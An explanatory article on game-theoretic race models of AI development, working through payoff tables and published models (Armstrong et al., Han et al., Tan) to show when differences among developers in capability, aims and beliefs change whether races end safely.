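# Differences among AI developers in models of competitive races

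## How race models work and how developers can differ

A race model is a mathematical game in which developers compete to finish a technology first and can gain speed by giving up safety. Researchers use these models mainly to think about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where a developer may be a company, a laboratory or a state. Later authors treat the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) as the foundation. In that model, each team cuts precautions to get ahead, the other teams respond by cutting theirs, and the race can settle at a level of danger that no team would have accepted if working alone.

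The simplest race models are symmetric, meaning that every developer has the same payoffs, beliefs and options. Actual AI developers differ in their abilities, their goals and how likely they think a disaster is. Leaving out these differences, known as heterogeneity, makes the mathematics much easier and sometimes does not affect the model's conclusion. In other cases it reverses the conclusion, which a game with two players and two options is enough to show.

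### Two developers and one prize

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A game has players, options for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how good each outcome is for each player. The options can be fine-grained. Armstrong and colleagues let a team pick any level of safety between 0 and 1, and in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) each laboratory picks the share of its computing power that goes into capability research. Two options are enough for this section.

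Suppose two developers each choose once, at the same time, to be Careful or Fast. The prize for finishing first is worth 10. A Fast developer always beats a Careful one, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. A Careful winner does no harm. A Fast winner causes a disaster with probability 0.3, in which case neither developer gets the prize and each loses D, which is how bad that developer considers the disaster. The numbers are illustrative, and only the pattern matters.

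Two Careful developers split the prize of 10, so each expects 5. A Fast developer facing a Careful one always wins but keeps the prize only 70% of the time, so its expected payoff is 7 − 0.3D. The Careful developer gets no prize and has the same expected loss, so its payoff is −0.3D. Two Fast developers each expect 3.5 − 0.3D.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Payoff | D = 4 | D = 12 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
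| Careful against Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast against Careful | 7 − 0.3D | 5.8 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Careful against Fast | −0.3D | −1.2 | −3.6 | −6 |
| Fast against Fast | 3.5 − 0.3D | 2.3 | −0.1 | −2.5 |

A developer's best reply is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other developer does. When D = 4, a developer facing a Careful rival earns 5.8 by choosing Fast and 5 by choosing Careful. If the rival is Fast, it earns 2.3 by choosing Fast and loses 1.2 by choosing Careful. Fast is better either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. Two such developers therefore earn 2.3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had chosen Careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off.

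With D = 20, the best reply depends on the rival. A developer that chooses Fast against a Careful rival now earns only 1, so Careful is the better reply. Against a Fast rival, Fast is still better, with a payoff of −2.5 rather than −6. The best reply to a Careful rival changes at about D = 6.7, where 7 − 0.3D falls to 5.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. Two developers with D = 4 have one equilibrium, in which both choose Fast. With D = 20 they have two, one in which both choose Careful and one in which both choose Fast. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains this kind of situation with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart, so neither would leave alone once both are in the same shop. The paper adds that a player who knows the equilibria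 knows which outcomes would last, but not what the other player will do. At D = 20 a developer should choose Careful only if it thinks its rival is at least about 47 per cent likely to do the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers might reach a bad equilibrium in small steps, with each team cutting its safety a little in response to the last cut by the others.

The published model closest to this example is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The first to arrive gets A, the other gets B, and a country on the baseline path beats an accelerating one with some probability x below one half. If either accelerates, both pay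 a cost c. Acceleration is dominant when the expected gain from jumping ahead, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds c. When c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

People who dispute whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma mostly disagree about these magnitudes. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, which corresponds to D = 20. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets the value of a joint pause at zero and finds that a pause can hold once the chance of disaster passes W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), the threshold is 10 per cent. For someone who accepts the same formula but puts D close to W, it is about 50 per cent.

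### Shared risk and private risk

The disaster in the example is a shared risk because it harms both developers, whichever of them caused it. Against a Fast rival, both of a developer's possible payoffs include −0.3D, so Fast comes out 3.5 ahead whatever D is. Fear of the disaster therefore cannot deter a developer from choosing Fast when its rival is going to be Fast anyway.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who each decide when to deploy a powerful AI system. The first to deploy and the follower face the same expected loss from a disaster, so the loss cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Deployment begins once the system's value reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the cost of investment, S the follower's share of the prize and π the chance that the system is safe. The size of the catastrophe, D, is not in this expression,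 and Tan concludes that a bigger catastrophe would not deter either player from deploying.

Tan's conclusion depends on assuming that the rival will accelerate. He notes that Abraham and colleagues study players who have not yet decided whether to race, whereas he studies a race already under way. In the Careful/Fast game, D matters a lot against a Careful rival. The cancellation therefore holds for a developer that is sure its rival will accelerate, but it is too pessimistic for one that has real doubt.

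Private risk, unlike shared risk, harms only the developer that takes it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game with private risk, in which each unsafe choice by a company raises the chance that it fails at the end and loses everything it earned in the race, including the prize. If the disaster in the Careful/Fast game fell only on the Fast winner, the Careful loser would get 0 and two Fast developers would get 3.5 − 0.15D each. A developer with D above about 23 would then stay Careful even against a Fast rival, whereas no value of D is high enough for that when the risk is shared.

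### Copying instead of calculating

To choose a best reply, players must know the payoffs and reason through them. An evolutionary game doesn't require this. Each player in a population follows some strategy and occasionally looks at another player, whose strategy it is more likely to copy if that player is doing well.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race that takes W rounds. A safe player gives up some of its payoff each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player gives up nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but runs a risk, p, of a setback that wipes out its gains. Some players are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are safe in the first round and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. A player with payoff f copies the strategy of a player with payoff g with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(g − f))), where β sets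 how strongly the difference in payoffs affects copying. At β = 0 the probability is always 1/2, and at high β the strategy with the higher payoff nearly always spreads.

Which strategy takes over in the long run depends on risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant when it does better, on average, against an opponent who is equally likely to follow either of the two strategies being compared. Consider a short race for a huge final prize B. Two safe players split the prize after W rounds, so each gets B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe players also split it, but s times sooner, and keep it only if they escape the setback, so each averages (1 − p)sB/(2W). Everyone is therefore better off safe when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize and leaves the other next to nothing, so safety spreads only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5 the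 two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, the population moves toward unsafe development even though everyone would do better if all were safe. Han and colleagues report that these thresholds do not change in short races when the players share the risk. In long races, sharing the risk makes risky development more attractive to the individual player.

The same test can be applied to the Careful/Fast table. At D = 20, Careful scores 5 − 6 = −1 over the two possible rivals and Fast scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so caution would spread as developers copied one another. At D = 12, Careful scores 1.4 and Fast scores 3.3, so a population of developers would tend to leave the safe equilibrium, even though it exists for two developers with D = 12.

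### The ways in which developers can differ

In the model by Han and colleagues, players differ only in their strategies, and any player could adopt any other's. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric evolutionary games*, define a symmetric game this way and remark that interactions in nature are almost never symmetric. They distinguish asymmetry that comes from the players' surroundings from asymmetry in the players themselves. *Asymmetric evolutionary games with environmental feedback* (2018) lists size, strength, speed and access to resources among the features that most evolutionary models ignore. The distinction between surroundings and players applies fairly well to AI. Cheap electricity is part of a developer's surroundings, while its founders' view of disaster belongs to the developer itself. A laboratory that copies a successful rival's policy does not also get the rival's chips,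 so the policy may produce different results there.

For race models, the differences that matter fall under five heads.

- Capability is how able a developer is, or how far along. Roussel and colleagues give one state a lead over the other, and its chance of winning grows with the gap. Each state either races or pauses. For some values the outcome is lopsided: the frontrunner, likely to win anyway and afraid of catastrophe, pauses, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and races. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes in passing that unequal odds can even put the two sides in different games, with the favourite preferring a race to a joint pause and the other side not.
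- Aims cover everything a developer counts as good or bad: the worth of the prize, the size of D, and its enmity towards rivals, meaning how bad it would find their safe success.
- Beliefs are about what will happen. A developer with D = 20 that puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 instead of 0.3 expects 9 − 2 = 7 from going Fast against a Careful rival, and goes Fast. An observer could not tell it from a developer that cares little about disaster. Tan looks at a belief that several heads of AI companies have voiced, that their own safety work is better than their rivals'. In his model such a belief adds D times the supposed difference in safety to the gain from deploying first, so the players most afraid of catastrophe can be in the greatest hurry.
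- Response rules say how a developer reacts to events. The conditional strategy is one. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people took account of the opponent's last move and of their own position, and those behind leaned more towards unsafe choices. At the far end are players who choose safety whatever it costs them.
- Influence is how much one developer's conduct affects what others do, for instance in models such as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which place the race on a network.

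A type is a class of developers with its own payoffs, beliefs or response rule. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs and differing perceptions among possible extensions of their model, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about how bad a disaster would be to later work. So neither paper covers a race between a developer that greatly fears disaster and one that does not.

### Why an average developer misleads

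When a developer with D = 4 races one with D = 20 and each knows the other's payoffs, the only equilibrium is for both to go Fast. The less fearful developer goes Fast because that is better for it whatever its rival does. The more fearful one would prefer that both be Careful, but its best reply to a Fast rival is Fast, which gives it −2.5 instead of −6. If it alone chose Careful, it would give up its chance at the prize, and the probability of disaster would stay at 0.3 because the Fast rival would win. A rule that bound both to Careful would give each of them 5, so even the developer with D = 4 would gain, since it gets 2.3 from the race.

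Suppose a modeller simplifies by replacing the pair with two average developers, each with D = 12, the mean of 4 and 20. Going Fast against a Careful rival then earns 3.4, less than the 5 from staying Careful, so it is an equilibrium for both to stay Careful. The modeller would report that a safe outcome can hold if the developers trust each other. This is false for the actual pair, because the developer with D = 4 would go Fast even if it were certain that the other would be Careful.

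The two developers' payoffs from going Fast against a Careful developer are 5.8 and 1, and the mean, 3.4, is exactly what the average developer gets. But averaging can give the wrong equilibria, because a developer's choice changes at D = 6.7 and the two developers are on opposite sides of that threshold. A safe equilibrium in this game requires both values of D to be above 6.7, and the mean can be well above it when the lower value is not. Averaging can therefore predict a safe equilibrium that does not exist, but here it never misses one that does. Some differences between developers do not affect the equilibria. Developers with D = 10 and D = 20 have the same two equilibria as a pair with D = 15, so a uniform model would work for them.

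Economists have long argued over a similar shortcut. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) criticized macroeconomists for letting one "representative" person stand in for a varied population. He called this unjustified and usually misleading, even when every member of the population behaves rationally. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv show that a representative who inherits the structure of the population's preferences exists only under strong restrictions on those preferences. A race adds a further problem because each developer also reacts to the other, so one that would go Fast in any case can lead another to go Fast when it otherwise would not.

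### Differences of luck and differences of type

Many race models include developers of unequal capability but otherwise treat them alike. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a capability drawn at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum equally likely. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. All teams draw from the same range, have the same enmity towards each other, and place the same values on success and disaster. When teams know their own capability but not their rivals', they all use the same rule to choose a level of safety based on their capability, so they act differently only because their capabilities differ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates this model, notes that every firm's chance of winning is equal when averaged over the possible capabilities, so a single formula gives every firm's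 expected payoff.

One can tell the two kinds of model apart by swapping the names of two developers before the race begins. If the swap changes nothing, the model is uniform, even if the developers become unequal during the race. The swap changes the game if one developer starts ahead or always fears disaster more than the others do.

Rivals can learn a developer's lasting type and plan around it, but they cannot do this with a draw they have not seen. Suppose a coin toss sets each developer's D at 4 or 20, and each developer sees only its own result. A developer that draws 4 goes Fast as before. One that draws 20 faces a rival that is equally likely to have drawn 4 or 20. If it expects developers with D = 20 to be Careful, it gets an average of −0.5 from Careful and −0.75 from Fast, so it stays Careful. Everyone going Fast is also an equilibrium. If the same developer knew that its rival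 had D = 4, it would go Fast.

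## The case for treating developers as alike

Modellers who treat developers as identical do so partly for convenience, and usually know that the developers differ. Assuming symmetry leaves fewer games to consider. Of the 144 distinct two-player, two-option games, 12 are symmetric, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theoretic benchmark of AI safety risks, concentrates on six of those. Every finite symmetric game also has at least one equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy (sometimes a randomised one), so the analyst always has a solution to study.

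That is a reason to start with uniform models, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate. The better argument is that competition overrides the differences between developers. If a careful developer must either match a reckless one or drop out, a model that ignores its carefulness loses very little accuracy.

### Short races

Han and colleagues' race game lets readers check each step of this argument. In each round, the developers share a market worth b in proportion to their speed, and a safe developer pays a cost c for its precautions. A race counts as short when the prize B, divided by the number of rounds W, is much larger than b. In one of the paper's simulations, B is 10,000 and W is 100, so the prize averages 100 per round, while the market is worth 4.

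When b and c are negligible, only the prize, the unsafe developer's speed s and its probability p of a ruinous setback remain. Payoffs in the table are in units of B/(2W), the amount each of two safe developers earns per round.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Payoff | s = 1.5, p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe against safe | 2s(1 − p) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
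| Safe against unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | s(1 − p) | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Both of the paper's thresholds follow from the second column. Joint safety has the higher payoff when 1 > s(1 − p), so the first threshold is p = 1 − 1/s. The threshold for copying depends on the total payoff against a safe rival and an unsafe one, which is 1 + 0 for safe play and 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p) = 3s(1 − p) for unsafe play. The totals are equal at p = 1 − 1/(3s). The factor of 3 arises because an unsafe developer gets two shares of the prize against a safe rival and one against an unsafe rival.

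At s = 1.5, these thresholds are the 33% and 78% already mentioned. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. Below it is an innovation zone, where unsafe development both spreads and yields a higher average payoff, and above it is a compliance zone, where safe development does both. When they simulated a population of 100 players, unsafe play dominated at p = 0.6, and the safe and conditionally safe strategies dominated at p = 0.9.

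Players who calculate their best reply switch at a different point, 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. At p = 0.5, a developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. At p = 0.7, two safe developers have no reason to change, but a population of imitators would still drift away from safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a similar game with different payoffs. If players in that game are always safe or always unsafe, mutual unsafety is the only equilibrium when p is below about 0.52, mutual safety is the only one when p is above about 0.92, and both are equilibria in between. Mutual safety can become the only equilibrium because a safe player in that game still earns a little while losing the race.

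The case for uniformity is that these formulas omit several ways in which developers can differ. They include neither b nor c, so developers may differ in what safety costs them or in what they earn along the way without changing the result. They also omit the size of B, so a company that values the prize twice as highly as its rival does will still make the same choice, as long as both think the prize is far larger than the market. The risk p does matter, but it can vary a good deal without changing the choice. A developer that faces a 40% risk and one that faces 60% will both go unsafe, although each would prefer that both stayed safe.

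Adding competitors increases the pressure. For N teams, the copying threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With five teams and s = 1.5, it rises to 94%, while the point at which safety is better for all stays at 33%. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

The 33% figure, though, depends on averaging payoffs over rounds, which means two unsafe developers benefit from finishing sooner even though neither gains on the other. If the prize were worth the same whenever it arrived, s would drop out of the comparison and joint safety would be better at any p above zero. The innovation zone therefore reflects a judgement about the value of getting AI sooner. It also reflects only the developers' interests, because the paper defines "social welfare" as the players' average payoff and includes no harm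 to the public.

### Long races and conditional safety

In a long race, which can last a million rounds in the simulations, the prize is too distant to matter, and developers' earnings come from the market. With the paper's values of b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, and if unsafe work is never detected, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 2 each before allowing for the setback. A safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 0.6, and its rival earns 2.4.

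Safety is better for everyone once p passes 50%. Players who are always safe spread against unsafe ones only when p is above 64%, because they keep losing market share to a faster rival. Conditionally safe players lose ground for only one round, so their threshold is much lower. Han and colleagues give it as 1/2 − (b − 2c)/(2b), which is 25% here. In a short race, conditionally safe players lose the prize if they play safe for even one round against an unsafe rival. Their retaliation comes too late, so their threshold is 78%, the same as for players who are always safe.

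Between the 25% threshold and 50%, the dilemma is reversed, and caution spreads even though unsafe development would benefit the players more. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

I would not lean on that number.

The paper's payoff table multiplies an always-unsafe player's earnings by 1 − p but doesn't reduce a conditional player's earnings, even though a conditional player facing an unsafe rival also plays unsafe from the second round on. If the conditional player ran the same risk, its threshold would be 50%. The supplement's variant with fully shared risk also gives 50%, and the reversed dilemma then disappears. Conditional players would still do better than always-safe players, whose threshold is 64%.

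The claim that competition overrides differences therefore fits long races poorly. Two populations with the same payoffs can reach different outcomes because their members respond to rivals differently. In a long race, always-safe players also spread at any value of p if unsafe developers have a 50% chance each round of being exposed and earning nothing. The same monitoring changes almost nothing in a short race, because the prize is much larger than a lost round of income.

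### When a larger catastrophe deters nobody

The worst outcome for a developer in a short race of this kind is ending up with nothing. Tan adds a catastrophe in which each player loses D, and his model gives the strongest mathematical support for ignoring how developers feel about disaster.

A player who deploys first pays I and, if the system is safe, keeps all of its value V except the follower's share S. If π is the probability that the system is safe, leading is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I and following is worth SπV − (1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

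Suppose, for example, that I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0, so the winner takes everything, and that the system is currently worth V = 20.

| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from leading | −14 | −194 |
| Payoff from following | −20 | −200 |
| Gain from leading instead of following | 6 | 6 |
| V above which leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| V above which leading is worth more than nothing | 37.5 | 262.5 |
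| V above which deployment benefits the two players jointly | 62.5 | 512.5 |

In both columns, a player with no rival would not deploy, because deployment loses money on average. If a rival is about to deploy, the player deploys first because it then loses slightly less. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which players race even though neither would deploy alone. It runs from 12.5 to 37.5 in the first column and from 12.5 to 262.5 in the second. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the V at which a lone player would deploy but doesn't change the V at which players start to race.

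Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a state that holds back can expect to survive, so the harm from war counts only against striking first, and greater harm makes a first strike less attractive. In Tan's model of the AI race, a player that holds back still suffers the catastrophe if the rival's system fails.

Tan gives both players the same D and leaves unequal values to future research, but the subtraction does not depend on that assumption. Each player's D appears only in its own two payoffs, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A player with D = 100 and a player with D = 1,000 both gain 6 by leading, so a modeller who gave them the same D would predict their behaviour correctly. No other result in the literature comes closer to showing that a difference in aims does not matter.

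Tan's remedies don't depend on who the developers are either. He would make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit. This lowers only the payoff from leading, so it doesn't cancel out. Full correction takes a deposit of 2D, one D for each player, and he concedes that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin. Sharing the prize also works. In the example, the follower would need 40% of it at D = 100 and about 49% at D = 1,000 to bring deployment up to the jointly beneficial level.

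The cancellation depends on π being the same whether a player leads or follows. Tan assumes that safety research makes π rise over time, yet he compares leading and following at a single moment, as if the rival would deploy at once. Suppose instead that the rival would wait a little, until π reached 0.85. The gain from leading at V = 20 is then 6 − 0.05D. That is 1 at D = 100 and −44 at D = 1,000, so the player with more to fear now holds back and the other doesn't. Five percentage points of extra safety are enough to bring D back into the decision. (Unequal beliefs about whose system is safer also break the cancellation.)

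*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race between two profit-maximising firms that can keep adjusting their speed. The firms advance capabilities, while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once capabilities outrun safety, the firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end profits for both. If capabilities start level with safety and the firms' discount rate meets a certain condition, racing forever is the only equilibrium outcome. A higher risk of disaster favours slowing down, and so does a lower discount rate, because it makes the future profits the firms could lose worth more. Faster safety progress also helps, but racing forever remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

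Roussel and colleagues also include the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence in a state's choice between racing and pausing, and argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that are as alike as Tan's players. It disagrees with Tan because it makes a different assumption about what a player expects to happen if it waits, and adding different types of player would not settle that disagreement.

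### The selection argument

The selection argument is that a developer will not last if it has its own reasons to go slowly and does so even when speed would be more profitable. It loses customers to faster rivals, then investors, then the staff who want to work at the frontier, so the developers that remain are those that competed.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian 1950) is the classic source for the idea in economics. Alchian argued that the economy selects firms by the profits they actually make, whatever their motives or reasoning. In his example, travellers leave Chicago by roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will be found later without knowing their plans. Alchian added that firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and that copying and survival together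 make the surviving firms alike.

Anthropic used a version of this reasoning in its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026, when it dropped an earlier commitment to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the careful ones could no longer carry on their safety work. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore changed its commitment because it expected competitive pressure, before it had suffered in the market. This supports the case for uniform conduct, but one developer's forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened to it if it had kept the commitment.

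The economics behind the argument is also weaker than it looks. Alchian's criterion for selection is relative, so a firm can win by outperforming its rivals even if they all perform poorly. Selection can only favor kinds of firm that exist, so if every developer were careful, the winner would be careful too. The argument predicts recklessness only if at least one developer is already reckless or becomes so by experimenting.

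Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe how a market might remove firms that do not maximise profit, either because they run out of retained earnings or because they fail to raise capital. A developer that lives on its investors' money can survive without retained earnings for as long as they keep paying, which depends on what they believe and how long their own wealth lasts. A philanthropist who values caution, or a parent company with other income, could keep a slow laboratory going for years. Blume and Easley also report work by Dutta and Radner on firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends. These firms pay out so much that a run of losses can bankrupt them, so the firms most likely to survive are those that follow some other rule.

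Selection also takes time. Economists who defended it, such as Enke in 1951, claimed only that it works in the long run and among firms in active competition. Short races, where the pressure to cut safety is greatest, leave little time for it. In such races, income along the way is also trivial compared with the prize, so a developer's current profits are weak evidence of whether it is likely to win. Long races give selection time to work, but Han and colleagues find that safe strategies can prosper in them.

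Having only four or five developers weakens selection because luck can decide who is left. Alchian himself warned against reading skill into survival, using an example in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and about a hundred pairs are still playing ten years later. But having few firms can also sharpen selection. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power can improve its odds of outlasting its rivals by giving up profit, provided that doing so hurts them more than it hurts the firm itself.

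The Careful/Fast game has this feature. At D = 20, a developer that switches from Careful to Fast against a Careful rival cuts its own payoff from 5 to 1 and the rival's from 5 to −6. It ends up 7 ahead, as it would at any value of D, because a shared loss cancels out when the two payoffs are compared, as in Tan's model. Selection can push a pair of developers into a race that neither would choose on its own payoffs if survival depends on beating one particular rival, but it need not do so if survival depends on staying solvent.

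Firms also cannot learn about shared catastrophes from selection until one happens. A private setback removes the firm that took the risk and leaves the careful ones in business, so others can learn from it. A shared catastrophe harms every firm, and until it happens, the firm taking the risk looks successful.

### When a uniform model is good enough

A uniform model gives the right answer when differences among developers do not change their choices. In a short race with s = 1.5, this is true if every developer's private risk is below 67%, since each then goes unsafe whatever the others do. Even if the average risk is above 67%, one developer's risk may be low enough for it to break a safe equilibrium. The condition is hard to check in practice. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, notes that the data needed to estimate the risks and gains of unsafe behaviour are usually missing early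 in a technology's development.

When the risk is shared, the main requirement for treating developers as alike is that each believes a rival is about to go ahead and that waiting would not make the eventual system any safer. Developers who believe this will race whether they fear catastrophe a little or a lot. Their differences begin to matter if some believe it and others think their rivals would also wait.

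Treating developers as alike also requires that each be free to choose any strategy in the model. Han and colleagues let every player adopt every strategy, so a careful player that is losing can turn reckless. A charter, a patient funder or a founder who refuses to race can prevent a real developer from making that switch. A uniform model may still be adequate if that developer is too small or too far behind to affect the others, but showing this requires evidence from outside the model.

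A model that treats developers as alike is often enough to study whether competitive pressure pushes towards danger, or whether a common rule could leave every developer better off. It also requires far fewer guesses about what goes on inside each company. But it is of little use for predicting which developer would slow down first or whether the others would follow.

Finally, the rivals have to be close in progress. Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring showed the runner-up to be far from deployment, the leader could stop worrying about being overtaken and wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. The pressure would return as the runner-up caught up, and Tan expects that a developer might rush out an unsafe system if it saw its rival about to deploy.

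## The case that capability gaps decide the outcome

In Tan's model, the leader can wait once its rival is far enough behind. Armstrong and colleagues turn that idea into a formula, in which the capability gap between the top two teams determines how much safety the winner keeps. Even if the teams in two races have identical aims, one race can end safely and the other in disaster solely because of a difference in ability. Gaps also matter in later models, but in some of them a wide gap is more dangerous than a close race.

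### Capability minus safety

As described earlier, each team draws its capability at random, and the team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Let n be the number of teams, μ the maximum capability, and s a team's level of safety, from 0 to 1. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams, and 0 in a disaster. If e is 1, losing to a rival whose AI works is as bad as a disaster.

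Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much skill counts compared with dropping precautions. At μ = 0.5, even the least skilled team possible can beat a fully careful rival by dropping precautions. At μ = 10, dropping precautions helps only against rivals of similar skill.

Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. It becomes a little more likely to win, and winning instead of an equally safe rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. But whenever it would have won anyway, its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The team stops lowering its safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss.

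If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, so the team gains esε/μ and loses ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). A team might not know its own capability because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, AI groups know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.

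If each team knows only its own capability x, stronger teams choose more safety but still end up with higher scores, so the strongest team wins. With two teams, a team of capability x wins with probability x/μ, so a small cut ε in its safety loses it εx/μ. The cut also gains it esε/(μ(1 − s′)) by raising its chance of winning, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. This gain is larger when s′ is higher, because stronger teams then give up more of their advantage for safety, which brings scores closer together and makes a rival easier to overtake. The gain and the loss are equal when s = x/(e + 1). A weak team takes few precautions because its low safety does harm only if it wins, and it wins only if its rival is weaker still.

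If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ as well. Staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 at e = 1 and 0.6 at e = 0.5. (The enmity in this formula is the runner-up's, which matters once teams differ in enmity.)

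| What teams know | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Own capability x | x/k, where k = en − e + 1 | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k, otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ e |

For two teams with enmity e = 1 and the importance of skill set at μ = 2, the risk is 0 if teams know no one's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues call this increase in danger with knowledge an information hazard. Halving the enmity lowers the last two risks to 19% and 23%. When skill counts for little, low enmity can also reverse their order. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

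### Close races and extra teams

With full information, a leader whose runner-up is equally capable takes no precautions, because the runner-up would undercut any it took. The risk falls linearly as the capability gap Δ widens and reaches zero at Δ = e, where the runner-up would rather see a safe rival win than win recklessly itself.

Replacing the random gap with its average would underestimate the danger, because a leader cannot be more than fully safe and so very wide gaps do not offset narrow ones. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the average gap is 2/3, which implies a risk of 1/3, but the true risk is 5/12. At μ = 10, the average gap is 3.3, which implies no risk. The true risk is about 10%, all of it from the 19% of races in which the teams are within 1 of each other.

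The effect of extra teams depends on what teams know and on μ. The table gives the risk of disaster at e = 1.

| What teams know | μ = 2, 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | μ = 10, 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 33% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% | 10% | 14% | 22% |

With full information, adding a team always raises the risk because it narrows the average gap between the top two teams. With n teams, that gap is μ/(n + 1), so a third team reduces it from μ/3 to μ/4. When teams know only their own capability, an additional team makes every team less careful at a given level of capability, but it also makes a weak winner less likely, and only weak teams take risks. At e = 1, adding a third team lowers the overall risk once μ exceeds about 5. Adding more teams eventually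 raises the risk again, and at μ = 10 it is back up to 9% with ten teams.

### When the better team can lose

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, even the slightest lead in score guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) calls that a strong assumption and replaces it. It keeps the rest of the model for two states, but a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time at m = 1, 82% at m = 5 and 99.8% at m = 20. As m grows, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

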